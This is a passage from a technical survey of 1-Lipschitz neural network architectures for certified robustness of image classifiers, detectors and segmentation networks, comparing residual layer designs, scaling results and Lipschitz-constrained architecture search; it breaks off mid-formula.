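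*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou et al., 2023) argues that the bound for a residual block, 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of its branch, is rarely tight because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. That is true of a typical direction, but the Lipschitz constant depends on the worst one. A large random orthogonal matrix rotates different planes by angles from 0 to 180 degrees, so it barely turns some directions. A block with this matrix as its branch nearly doubles vectors in those directions, so its constant is close to 2. Much of the looseness must then come from combining blocks, because the next block is unlikely to stretch the same direction.

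### Averaging the skip and the branch

The simplest remedy is to replace the sum with a weighted average, αf(x) + (1 − α)x, where α is a learned number between 0 and 1. By the triangle inequality, this block is 1-Lipschitz whenever f is. Su and colleagues use it in their orthogonal networks.

However, averaging shrinks the signal. With α = 1/2 and the 90-degree rotation, each block multiplies every distance by 0.71, so twelve blocks divide both distances and gradients by 64. A weighted average of two different vectors of equal length is shorter than either, so a block with α strictly between 0 and 1 preserves all distances only if f(x) equals x plus a constant, in which case the block only adds a bias.

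Su and colleagues also describe a skip connection that avoids this loss. It splits the channels into halves, applies a separate function to each half, and joins and permutes the results. Since the two functions receive different channels, the block's constant is the larger of their constants. The block preserves distances if both functions do.

In practice, averaging worked better than splitting the channels. Su and colleagues trained three versions of a 22-layer orthogonal network on CIFAR-10. The version without skip connections reached 69.6% clean accuracy and 59.2% under an attack of size 36/255. Splitting the channels raised these figures to 75.2% and 66.0%, and averaging raised them to 87.8% and 76.5%. Skip connections therefore help even when the linear layers already preserve the gradient. The experiment does not show how much they help certification, because Su and colleagues measured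 robustness only by accuracy under attack.

### A linear branch

LiResNet, the regularised network that Hu, Zou and colleagues introduced, keeps the plain sum but removes the activation from the branch. Its block computes x + Conv(x), and a MaxMin activation follows the block. The block's exact Lipschitz constant is ‖I + W‖, as it is for a spatial MLP with a skip connection, but W is now the convolution's matrix. A program can merge the two terms into one convolution by adding 1 to the central kernel entry that connects each channel to itself, and then run the power method on the result. For the branch −x/2, this gives the correct value of 0.5.

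The residual block can represent only what a single convolution can, so its benefit must come from training. When the weights are near zero, a plain convolution blocks the signal and the gradient, but the residual block passes both on almost unchanged. In a network of L blocks, Hu, Zou and colleagues also divide the branch's output by √L and multiply each of its channels by a learned number. Both changes keep the block linear. If every branch returned a vector of the same length as its input and perpendicular to it, twelve blocks would make the signal 64 times as long without the division, but only 1.6 times as long with it.

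The table compares this block with a plain convolution and with an ordinary residual block, which has two convolutions with a MaxMin between them. All networks have 256 channels and use the same loss. The figures are CRA at 36/255, in per cent.

| Dataset | Blocks | Plain convolution | Ordinary residual block | Linear residual block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
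| CIFAR-10 | 18 | training failed | 60.1 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5 | 33.5 | 37.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | training failed | 33.6 | 38.0 |

The linear block beats the ordinary one by 5.2 to 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.7 to 4.4 points on CIFAR-100, with half as many convolutions per block. At six blocks, the ordinary residual network does worse than the one with no skip connections, which suggests that its loose bound hurts performance more than its skip connections help. According to the paper's text, ordinary residual networks get worse as they get deeper, but the figures show hardly any change for them and a clear decline only for the plain convolutional network.

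Extra depth helps LiResNet slightly. Going from 6 to 30 blocks raised CRA from 65.5% to 66.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.2% to 38.4% on CIFAR-100, and 36 blocks brought no further gain. On Tiny-ImageNet, CRA rose from 29.8% to a peak of 30.7% at 24 blocks and then fell slightly. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu and colleagues suggest that looseness in the layers' bounds compounds with depth and over-regularises the network. The power method gives each linear block an almost exact bound, so any such looseness in LiResNet would have to come from multiplying the blocks' bounds together.

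The linear block also helped in a transformer-like network that mixes positions with a spatial MLP. When Hu, Zou and colleagues used it in place of the transformer's usual two-layer residual block, CRA rose from 62.6% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.7% to 36.5% on CIFAR-100.

### Subtracting a gradient step

A branch can contain an activation and still give a 1-Lipschitz block if it has the right form. The convex potential layer (CPL), from Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, computes

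x − hWᵀσ(Wx + b), with h = 2/‖W‖².

The layer uses the same matrix W twice. Its activation σ must act on each value separately, never decrease, and have a slope of at most 1, as ReLU does. The addition rule bounds the layer's Lipschitz constant by 3, but the constant is in fact at most 1.

To prove this, take two inputs that differ by u. Let a = Wu be the difference just before the activation and s the difference just after it. Each entry of s has the same sign as the matching entry of a, or is zero, and is no larger in size. Therefore a·s is at least ‖s‖². The outputs differ by u − hWᵀs, and the squared length of this vector is

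‖u‖² − 2h(a·s) + h²‖Wᵀs‖² ≤ ‖u‖² − h(2 − h‖W‖²)‖s‖².

If h lies between 0 and 2/‖W‖², the last term subtracts something or nothing, so the outputs are never further apart than the inputs.

The layer is named after a convex function of x, called a potential, whose gradient is Wᵀσ(Wx + b). The layer takes one step of gradient descent on this function, as the attention layer of Furuya and colleagues does on a different function. Meunier and colleagues started from continuous motion, in which two points moving down the same convex function never get farther apart. The limit on h preserves this property when a single finite step replaces the motion.

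The same approach leads to two of the orthogonal layers when the motion follows Ax, where A is skew-symmetric, instead of a gradient. Because Ax is always perpendicular to x, the simple step x + Ax lengthens every vector that A does not send to zero. Evaluating the motion halfway between the start and the end of the step gives the Cayley transform. Solving the motion exactly gives the matrix exponential, which SOC uses.

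ReLU loses much less of the gradient inside a CPL than on its own. If W is a single row w of length 1, the layer computes x − 2w·ReLU(w·x). This is the Householder activation up to the sign of w, so it preserves the gradient's length, and w = (−1, 1)/√2 gives MaxMin. With a different activation σ that clips a single value to the range from −1/2 to 1/2, x − 2σ(x) is exactly the N-shaped function that MaxMin networks with spectral norms of at most 1 cannot represent.

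A CPL with several rows can still lose information because it uses one step size for all of them. For example, with W = diag(1, 1/√2), ReLU and no bias, the step size is 2. The layer then maps the first value x₁ to −|x₁|, which preserves its magnitude, but it maps the second value x₂ to x₂ − ReLU(x₂), so every positive x₂ becomes zero.

### A separate step size for each unit

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, generalise the CPL by giving each unit its own step size. With W transposed to match their notation, the layer is

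x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The layer is 1-Lipschitz if T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. The proof is the same as for the CPL, except that each unit's contribution has its own weight. Choosing T = ‖W‖²I gives back the CPL.

The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) sets T_ii = Σ_j |WᵀW|_ij · q_j/q_i, where the q_i are learned positive numbers. If all q_i are equal, T contains the sums that AOL uses to rescale a matrix. For W = diag(1, 1/√2), this gives T = diag(1, 1/2). The layer's second output is then −|x₂|, so the layer no longer erases positive values of x₂.

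Araujo and colleagues show that any valid T also makes the linear layer WT^(−1/2)x + b 1-Lipschitz, so each linear method has a residual counterpart. The CPL corresponds to spectral normalisation and the SLL to AOL. If W has perpendicular columns of length 1, T can be the identity. The linear version then preserves the length of its input, and the residual version with ReLU applies a separate reflection for each column.

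Neither MaxMin nor β-Abs can be used as σ in these layers. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* states that the SLL works with any 1-Lipschitz activation, which is wrong. If W and T are both the identity and σ is MaxMin, the layer maps a pair with x₂ > x₁ to (x₁ − 2x₂, x₂ − 2x₁), so changing the input by (1, −1) changes the output by (3, −3). A certificate that assumes a constant of 1 would give radii three times too large. β-Abs fails in the same way, because x − 2|x| equals 3x for negative x. Either activation can safely be applied after the layer.

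The more general scaling has not produced better results. In the 2024 comparison by Prach and colleagues, the CPL beat the SLL on all four datasets. Hu, Zou and colleagues put SLL layers into a LiResNet with 12 blocks and 512 channels and obtained a CRA of 59.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.9% for their own block. Lai and colleagues later found a gap of only 1.3 points in a similar test, so the size of the disadvantage depends heavily on the training set-up. Araujo and colleagues have added an erratum saying that the numerical results in the published version of their paper are inaccurate because of an implementation fault, so older comparisons may include inaccurate SLL results.

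### The sandwich layer

Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, also build the activation into the layer, but without a skip connection. Their sandwich layer computes

√2 AᵀΨσ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries and AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. An extended Cayley transform produces A and B from free parameters. Ψ rescales each unit before the activation and reverses the scaling afterwards, which lets training change the activation's shape without making it steeper.

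The proof resembles the one for the CPL. Let u be the difference between two inputs, s the difference after the activation, and t = Ψs. The conditions on σ imply that ‖t‖² is at most √2 t·Bu. The squared length of the difference between the outputs is then

2‖Aᵀt‖² = 2‖t‖² − 2‖Bᵀt‖² ≤ ‖u‖² − ‖u − √2Bᵀt‖²,

which is at most ‖u‖².

With ReLU, this layer can represent the absolute value as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using the weights √2B = (1, −1) and √2A = (1, 1). A plain ReLU network limited to spectral norms of 1 cannot use these weights, because the product of their norms is 2. The condition on A and B still guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1. Wang and Manchester derived this condition from semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation that gives much tighter bounds than multiplying the layers' norms. They prove that a plain network satisfies such a semidefinite bound exactly when their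 construction can produce its weights.

The layer can be hard to train. Prach and colleagues left it out of their comparison because of severe vanishing gradients, documented in the *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”*. In their smallest network, the gradient had a norm of 0.18 at the last layer and 0.0000003 at the first. With 26 layers in between, each layer shrank it by about 40% on average. The starting weights may be part of the cause. When the free parameters are small, the Cayley transform makes A close to the identity and B close to zero, so the layer's output hardly depends on its input. The convolutional version is also slow because each layer needs two Fourier transforms and two inverse ones.

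### Residual dense layers

The idea behind LiResNet's block applies directly to dense layers. A residual dense layer computes (I + W)x, and the power method gives its Lipschitz constant. The *Recipe* paper also introduces an orthogonal version, the Cholesky-orthogonalised residual dense (CHORD) layer. It applies the Cholesky formula to I + V, where V contains the free parameters, and multiplies the input by the resulting matrix. The residual form only changes the parameterisation, so that V = 0 gives the identity, and the layer has no separate skip path at run time.

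Hu and colleagues added eight dense layers near the end of a LiResNet and compared several types, keeping everything else the same. The table shows CRA at 36/255, in per cent.

| Dense layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| CHORD | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| Matrix exponential | 78.1 | 49.8 |
| Cayley | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| Lipschitz regularisation | 77.0 | 48.2 |
| Sandwich | 76.1 | 48.3 |
| SLL | 75.6 | 48.9 |
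| AOL | 75.4 | not reported |

CHORD and the matrix exponential performed equally well on CIFAR-10, but an epoch took 32 seconds with CHORD and 51 with the exponential. The sandwich layer trained without collapsing here, so its vanishing gradients may be a problem mainly in deep stacks. SLL and sandwich, the two layers with a built-in activation, performed worse than all three orthogonal layers.

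In a separate step of the same study, replacing eight plain dense layers with CHORD layers raised CRA by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100. This swap made the layers both orthogonal and residual, so it does not show how much the residual form contributes.

### What 1-Lipschitz residual networks can represent

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove that 1-Lipschitz networks of CPL-type residual layers with ReLU can, in principle, approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set. Their networks start with a linear map that turns the input into a longer vector. Any number of CPL-type layers follow, and the output is the dot product of the final vector with a unit vector.

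The proof uses the fact that every continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minima of linear functions. Q computes all the linear functions at once, and residual layers with a single row then take maxima and minima of pairs, as in the MaxMin example. Piecewise linear functions can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function.

The theorem does not limit the norm of Q. Stacking n rows of length 1 can give a spectral norm of √n, so the product bound may be far above 1 even though the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. In practice, networks limit Q to a norm of 1, and the theorem does not cover them. Murari and colleagues suggest leaving Q free and penalising steep gradients at sampled points, but this penalty does not provide a certificate.

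Their second theorem removes this gap with a new architecture that needs only d + 3 values per layer for an input with d values, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image. The network carries a copy of the input, computes one linear function at a time, and keeps the running maxima and minima in the three extra values. It also needs linear maps between the residual layers. These can have a spectral norm of √2, for example when a map copies the input and also computes a linear function of it. The network is still 1-Lipschitz, because the constraints ensure that neither the copy nor any of the three extra values changes by more than the input does. A program that multiplies spectral norms would instead report a bound that grows exponentially with depth.

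Neither theorem establishes how accurate a trained network will be. Murari and colleagues report no experiments, and they prove that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them. The number of layers has no upper limit and may be enormous for a function as complicated as an image classifier's score. For functions with several outputs, they prove that their residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but the approximating network may itself have a Lipschitz constant above 1.

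## Choosing and searching for an architecture

The theorems on 1-Lipschitz residual networks allow any number of layers, but a designer must decide how to use limited memory and training time. More layers, wider layers and attention all help an ordinary classifier fit its data, but a certified network usually has no attention and soon stops benefiting from extra layers. In the *Recipe* study, Hu and colleagues report that LiResNet gained little beyond about a dozen blocks of 512 channels. At that size, it still could not completely fit the CIFAR-10 training images.

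### Why extra blocks stop helping

Hu and colleagues suspect that looseness in the blocks' bounds compounds with depth. Training would then flatten the network to keep the overall bound low, leaving less slope to separate the classes. They did not measure this looseness, so this remains a hypothesis.

Other experiments suggest that capacity is not the main obstacle. Prach and Lampert trained a convolutional and a dense 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, without random changes to the images and with a loss that penalised small margins. Both networks fit the training images robustly, and the dense one certified nearly all of them even at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. Both did much worse on test images. With the usual random changes, a convolutional network certified 93% of the training images at 36/255 but only 62% of the test images.

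These findings are compatible, because a network may be able to fit its data but fail to do so in a training run of ordinary length. Prach and Lampert note that robust fitting takes many epochs, and they expect larger models to help once training sets are much larger. A designer can tell poor fitting from poor generalisation by computing CRA on the training images. If it is low, the network needs more capacity or longer training. If it is high but test CRA is low, more data will probably help more than more layers.

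### Stem, backbone, neck and head

LiResNet consists of four parts:

- The **stem** is a single convolution that turns the image into a feature map with many channels.
- The **backbone** is a stack of residual blocks that extract features from this map.
- The **neck** consists of one or two layers that turn the map into a single vector.
- The **head** is the final layer, which computes one score per class.

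An ordinary residual network has the same overall shape, but its backbone uses batch normalisation throughout and its neck is usually just global average pooling. LiResNet's neck has learned layers instead, so a designer can add capacity there without lengthening the backbone.

### What the design-space study changed

Hu and colleagues started from a LiResNet with 12 blocks of 512 channels and changed one thing at a time. They kept the changes that helped enough and built on them. The table shows CRA at 36/255, in per cent.

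| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LiResNet) | 70.0 | 41.5 | – |
| Add 8 spatial MLPs after the last convolution | 70.2 | 41.2 | no |
| Add a spatial MLP after every convolution | 70.3 | 41.7 | no |
| Add 8 dense layers before the head | 73.4 | 43.6 | yes |
| Add 16 dense layers instead | 73.7 | 44.0 | no |
| Orthogonalise the neck with the Cholesky formula | 74.5 | 44.9 | yes |
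| Replace the 8 dense layers with CHORD layers | 75.6 | 46.5 | yes |
| Improve the generated training images | 78.1 | 50.1 | yes |

The spatial MLPs changed CRA by at most 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error on 10,000 test images. Giving 2 to 32 groups of channels their own mixing matrices also made little difference. The backbone's convolutions may already connect positions well enough.

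The eight dense layers brought a larger gain than any other single change to the architecture, 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. Each is 2,048 neurons wide in the final network, so together they hold 33.6 million weights, more than the 28.3 million in twelve 3×3 convolutions with 512 channels. They also need little computation. On a 16×16 map, one such convolution takes 18 times as many multiplications as all eight dense layers, because it applies its weights at every position.

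Dense layers of this size often make an ordinary network overfit, but Hu and colleagues argue that the limit on the Lipschitz constant prevents this in a certified network. Prach and Lampert found that after long training, a purely dense 1-Lipschitz network performed about as well as a convolutional one. Convolutions therefore seem to matter less for certified accuracy than for ordinary accuracy.

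In the study, Hu and colleagues orthogonalised only the dense layers. They kept Lipschitz regularisation for the backbone because orthogonal convolutions would have required Fourier transforms of large feature maps.

### How much came from generated images

The last row of the table understates the effect of generated images, because even the original LiResNet in the first row was trained with some. When Hu and colleagues trained the final architecture without any, CRA at 36/255 was 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 39.0% on CIFAR-100. Generated images added 8.9 and 11.1 points, compared with 5.6 and 5.0 for all the architectural changes combined.

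The images came from a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into new images resembling its training set. Three changes produced the gain in the table's last row. On CIFAR-10, a better diffusion model added 0.5 points. Removing the 20% of images whose labels an ordinary classifier rated least plausible added 0.4. Using three generated images for every real one, instead of equal numbers, added 1.6. On CIFAR-100, the same changes added 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 points. The removal step uses outside information, because the classifier was first trained on 940 million other images.

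Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so a network with a limited slope uses less of its capacity on outliers and on images close to the boundary between two classes. Consistent with this, training on generated images alone gave 75.4% on CIFAR-10, 6.2 points more than training on real images alone. But there were also many more generated images than real ones, and quantity alone may explain much of the gain. Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the number of real CIFAR-10 images raised CRA by about 5 points, even with the total amount of training held constant.

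Certified accuracies are comparable only between networks trained on similar data. On ImageNet, for example, the new architecture reached 38.3% at 36/255, compared with 35.0% for the original LiResNet. Only the new architecture was trained with generated images (two million), so the 3.3-point difference does not measure the architecture's contribution.

Randomized smoothing still certified more images. On CIFAR-10, the study's final design certified 69.5% of images at a radius of 0.25 and 35.1% at a radius of 1. The best smoothing results in the same comparison were 79.3% and 39.8%.

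### LipNeXt, LiResNet and BRONet

LipNeXt keeps LiResNet's overall layout, but its neck is only a pooling layer, so nearly all its weights are in the backbone. The *Recipe* study, by contrast, had put much of the extra capacity in the neck. Lai and colleagues built BRONet from BRO layers.

The table gives CRA in per cent without generated images, as Hu and colleagues report in the LipNeXt paper. The LiResNet in the table is the version with CHORD layers.

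| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 | CIFAR-100, 108/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83 | 69.8 | 42.9 | 40.2 | 19.2 | 26.2 | 8.9 |
| BRONet | 68–75 | 70.6 | 42.5 | 40.2 | 20.3 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | 71.2 | 45.9 | 41.3 | 21.8 | 32.0 | 15.2 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 44.1 | 22.2 | 35.0 | 18.0 |

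The smaller LipNeXt beats both older networks in every column with fewer parameters. Its lead over BRONet at 36/255 is largest on Tiny-ImageNet, at 3.0 points.

On CIFAR-10, the network with four times as many parameters gains 2.0 points of CRA at radius 36/255 but loses 2.6 points at 108/255. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further, clean accuracy kept rising while CRA fell, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Certified networks can therefore become too large for their data, although earlier designs were mostly too small.

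Generated images made larger networks worthwhile again. With them, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters beat BRONet at radius 36/255 by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 points on CIFAR-100. At radius 108/255, its lead was 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100. The extra capacity mainly raised clean accuracy and certified accuracy at small radii.

### Why SLL has two sets of results

Some older networks still have higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 at 108/255. The largest AOL network certifies 49.0%, though its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. The LipNeXt paper names this as the only exception to LipNeXt's lead, but its table also shows SLL X-Large, the largest SLL network, ahead at 47.1%.

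The *Recipe* study and the LipNeXt paper report different CRA for SLL X-Large on CIFAR-10. At the three usual radii, it is 65.8%, 58.4% and 51.3% in the *Recipe* study, and 64.8%, 55.7% and 47.1% in the LipNeXt paper. Neither paper explains the difference, but the likely cause is the implementation fault that Araujo and colleagues acknowledged in their erratum. Clean accuracy is 73.3% in both papers and the gap in CRA widens with the radius, as one would expect if the certificates had been corrected and the network left unchanged. On CIFAR-100, however, clean accuracy also differs (46.5% and 47.8%), so a corrected certificate cannot be the whole explanation there.

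The ranking of SLL and LipNeXt depends on which paper's figure for SLL is used. On CIFAR-100 at 108/255, *Recipe* reports 23.3% for SLL, which puts it ahead of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt at 22.2%. With the SLL figure in the LipNeXt paper, the two are tied.

### Results on ImageNet

The next table shows clean accuracy and CRA on ImageNet, in per cent. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for the two radii and set the largest radius in the training loss to 1.5 times the test radius.

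| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, for radius 36/255 | CRA, 36/255 | Clean, for radius 1 | CRA, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LiResNet with CHORD | 83 million | yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
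| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At a radius of 36/255, the larger LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet when neither trains with generated images, but it has about 23 times as many parameters. Training BRONet with generated images shrinks the lead to 0.5 points. The 8-point gain at a radius of 1 is over a LiResNet with about a fortieth of the parameters, and the table has no BRONet result at that radius. The main achievement is that a certified network of this size trains at all and still improves with size. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at 36/255 and 1.3 at radius 1, but also doubled the training time per epoch.

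### Width and depth

Hu and colleagues also varied LipNeXt's width (the number of channels) and depth (the number of blocks) on 400 randomly selected ImageNet classes. Each block contains two square matrices, so doubling the depth doubles the number of parameters, and so does widening the network by a factor of √2. The wider and deeper networks in each row of the table are therefore about the same size. The figures are CRA at a radius of 1, in per cent.

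| Parameters (millions) | Width at 32 blocks | CRA | Blocks at width 2,048 | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 1,024 | 22.9 | 8 | 22.4 |
| 135 | 1,456 | 24.5 | 16 | 24.7 |
| 270 | 2,048 | 26.2 | 32 | 26.2 |
| 540 | 2,896 | 28.2 | 64 | 26.9 |
| 1,070 | 4,096 | 30.0 | 128 | 26.8 |

Each doubling of the network's size by widening it added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth helped about as much up to 32 blocks and then hardly at all.

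In a further test, the researchers kept the size at about a billion parameters and made the network narrower as they added blocks. CRA was 28.6% with 8 blocks, 29.2% with 16, 30.0% with 32, 29.6% with 64 and 28.9% with 128. They conclude that 32 blocks are best. The network with 128 blocks has a width of 2,048 in both tests, but its CRA is 26.8% in one and 28.9% in the other. The researchers do not explain this difference, which is larger than the range of results in the second test. If 28.9% is correct, depth was still helping at 128 blocks.

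Every step in LipNeXt's backbone preserves the length of the gradient, so the product bound of the backbone is exact at any depth. If extra blocks really stop helping beyond 64, the cause must be something other than loose bounds accumulating with depth, such as harder optimisation or too little data.

### One architecture, two results

Certified networks are less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones, and the missing modules are an obvious possible cause. Prach and Lampert's experiment from the pooling section, which changed only a parameter of the loss, tests this explanation for all the missing modules together.

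They first looked for the design differences that matter most. Initialisation and batch normalisation caused most of the trade-off, especially in short training runs. Starting close to the identity suited certified accuracy, while clean accuracy needed random weights, so they used random orthogonal weights for both. They also found that a single normalisation of the network's final scores could take the place of batch normalisation for clean accuracy. They moved this step into the loss, so that the network itself stayed the same:

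CrossEntropy(Softmax(s / (std(s) + t) − y), y).

Here s is the list of scores, std(s) is their standard deviation, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Subtracting y lowers the correct class's score, so that class must outscore the others by a clear margin.

The parameter t determines whether the loss depends on the size of the scores. After the division, their standard deviation is std(s) / (std(s) + t). At t = 0 this is always 1, so a network with tiny margins has the same loss as one with large margins and the same relative scores. At t = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.01 becomes only 0.09, while one of 0.3 becomes 0.75. The network can then lower its loss by producing larger margins, which also give larger certified radii.

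Setting t = 0 produced the network with 93.2% clean accuracy and a CRA of zero, and t = 0.1 produced the one with 76.8% clean accuracy and a CRA of 61.7%. The missing modules therefore do not prevent high clean accuracy, and most of the gap in clean accuracy comes from requiring large margins. No value of t gave both high clean accuracy and a high CRA.

Prach and Lampert attribute much of the remaining difficulty to the data. They removed the 512 directions of greatest variance from the CIFAR-10 images, which left 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on the resulting images classified 85% of the test images correctly, but a 1-Lipschitz network certified only 9% of its training images, about as many as guessing would get right. Ordinary networks can thus use faint patterns that a certified network cannot, because a small perturbation can erase them.

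They also prove that a lack of data can make robust learning impossible in an extreme case. In their construction, each example has many features equal to 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule determines the label from them. Another feature, which is tiny, also reveals the label. A classifier that uses the tiny feature is always right but not robust. A perfectly robust classifier also exists, but learning it requires learning the arbitrary rule, and the number of examples needed for that grows exponentially with the number of features.

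### Converting a detector

Two recent projects converted existing designs for other tasks. Lébé and colleagues chose the SSD detector largely because its parts are easy to constrain. They ruled out transformers because they use attention, and found that some modules in the YOLO family and in two-stage detectors would be harder to control.

Besides ℓ2-norm pooling, LipSSD uses orthonormalised convolutions and GroupSort activations. Neither LipSSD nor the SSD it is compared with has batch normalisation, so removing batch normalisation does not explain the difference between them. The layer that predicts box positions remains unconstrained because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can perform regression.

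The conversion roughly doubles training time but adds no inference time, because the trained weights can be stored in ordinary convolutions. It also rules out starting from an ordinary network's pretrained weights, which do not meet the orthogonality constraint. The table shows mean average precision, which summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many false detections it makes. The ℓ2 attack targets the classification loss and has size 3 on Pascal VOC (everyday objects) and size 1 on KITTI (road scenes) and LARD (runways).

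| Dataset | SSD, clean | LipSSD, clean | SSD, attacked | LipSSD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 78.7 | 56.6 | 1.8 | 16.6 |
| KITTI | 79.8 | 76.8 | 22.9 | 65.3 |
| LARD | 95.1 | 94.8 | 2.6 | 22.4 |

The loss in clean precision depends heavily on the task. It is 22 points for the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, 3 points for the three classes of KITTI and almost nothing for runways.

The SLipSSD variant recovers part of the drop on Pascal VOC, reaching 65.1. It multiplies each convolution's output by √(fan-out/fan-in), where fan-in and fan-out are the numbers of connections into and out of a unit. This raises the Lipschitz constant wherever the number of channels grows. In a plain chain of layers with equal kernel sizes, the intermediate widths cancel, so going from 3 to 512 channels multiplies the bound by √(512/3), or about 13, regardless of depth.

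Lébé and colleagues also combined SLipSSD with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. Under attacks of size 5, the resulting model did slightly worse than an adversarially trained SSD against the two kinds of attack used in training, but better against the other four, by up to 15 points. A certified version of LipSSD would need a constrained box layer and a certificate that also covers the removal of overlapping boxes and the matching of predicted boxes to real objects.

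### Converting a segmentation network

Massena and colleagues went further and obtained real certificates for DeepLabV3. They replaced batch normalisation with batch centering and used the same √(fan-out/fan-in) factor to keep activations from getting too small. They divided sums of N branches by N and concatenations of N branches by √N. By the addition and concatenation rules, both operations then have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if each branch does.

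A segmentation certificate has to cover thousands of pixels at once. The network has one Lipschitz bound for its whole output, which limits how much a perturbation can change all the pixels' outputs combined. Massena and colleagues compute a radius for each pixel from its own margin, square these radii, and add them up from the smallest, stopping before the sum exceeds the squared size of the perturbation. The number of pixels included in the sum is the most an attacker can change. Suppose three pixels have radii of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.12. For a perturbation of size 0.1, the sum can be at most 0.01. The first two squared radii add up to 0.0025, but the third is 0.0144, so at most two pixels can change.

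On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the converted network guarantees an average pixel accuracy of 81.8% at a radius of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17. Randomized smoothing of an ordinary DeepLabV3 gave 83.1% and 84.8% on a sample of 100 images, with far more computation.

The guarantees for small objects are weaker than these averages. For people, the network's intersection over union (the overlap between predicted and true areas, divided by their combined area) is 47.4% on clean images. The guaranteed value falls to 11.4% at a radius of 0.05 and to 3.8% at 0.1.

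The constraints also reduce accuracy when certification is not the goal. When trained only for accuracy, the Lipschitz version reached a mean intersection over union of 51.8%, compared with 64.6% for the ordinary one. The gap in pixel accuracy was much smaller (92.1% compared with 94.4%). Unlike in Prach and Lampert's experiment, changing the loss did not close the gap, so the constrained layers themselves may reduce accuracy somewhat on this task. The version trained for accuracy was also too sensitive for useful certificates.

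With 30 images per batch, the constrained network took 2.36 times as long to train as the ordinary one, but with 100 it took only 1.09 times as long. Massena and colleagues attribute the drop to computing the constrained weights once per update, whatever the batch size. This explains only part of the drop, because if the extra time per update had stayed the same, the ratio at 100 images would have been about 1.4.

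### Putting Lipschitz constants into an automated search

Neural architecture search automates the choice of layers and connections. A common method builds a large network in which every connection is a weighted mixture of candidate operations. It trains the mixing weights together with the ordinary weights, keeps the operations with the largest mixing weights, and retrains the result. The candidates usually include max and average pooling, and the convolutions normally come with batch normalisation. Most networks this search can produce would therefore make poor certified classifiers.

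Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, added a Lipschitz limit to this kind of search. Their network consists of eight cells, each with two inputs and four computed nodes. Every node is a weighted sum over earlier nodes, and every connection chooses among eight operations: four kinds of convolution, 3×3 max pooling, 3×3 average pooling, a skip connection, and "zero", which removes the connection. The search estimates the network's Lipschitz bound as

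C · ∏ₖ ∏ⱼ Σᵢ βᵢⱼ Σₒ αₒ λₒ.

The products run over the cells k and their nodes j. βᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from node i to node j, αₒ is the weight of operation o on that connection, and λₒ is the operation's Lipschitz constant. C accounts for the classifier and the loss. The power method gives λₒ for convolutions. The other operations have fixed constants: 1 for max pooling and skip connections, 0 for "zero", and 1/√s for average pooling with stride s.

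To avoid relying on uncertain weights, Dong and colleagues draw α and β from log-normal distributions, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. A product of log-normal variables is again log-normal, and a sum is approximately so, which gives an approximate distribution for the whole bound. The search then requires the bound to stay below a target λ* with probability η, which they set to 0.9. If the logarithm of the bound has mean μ and standard deviation σ, this means

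ln λ* − μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(η) · σ,

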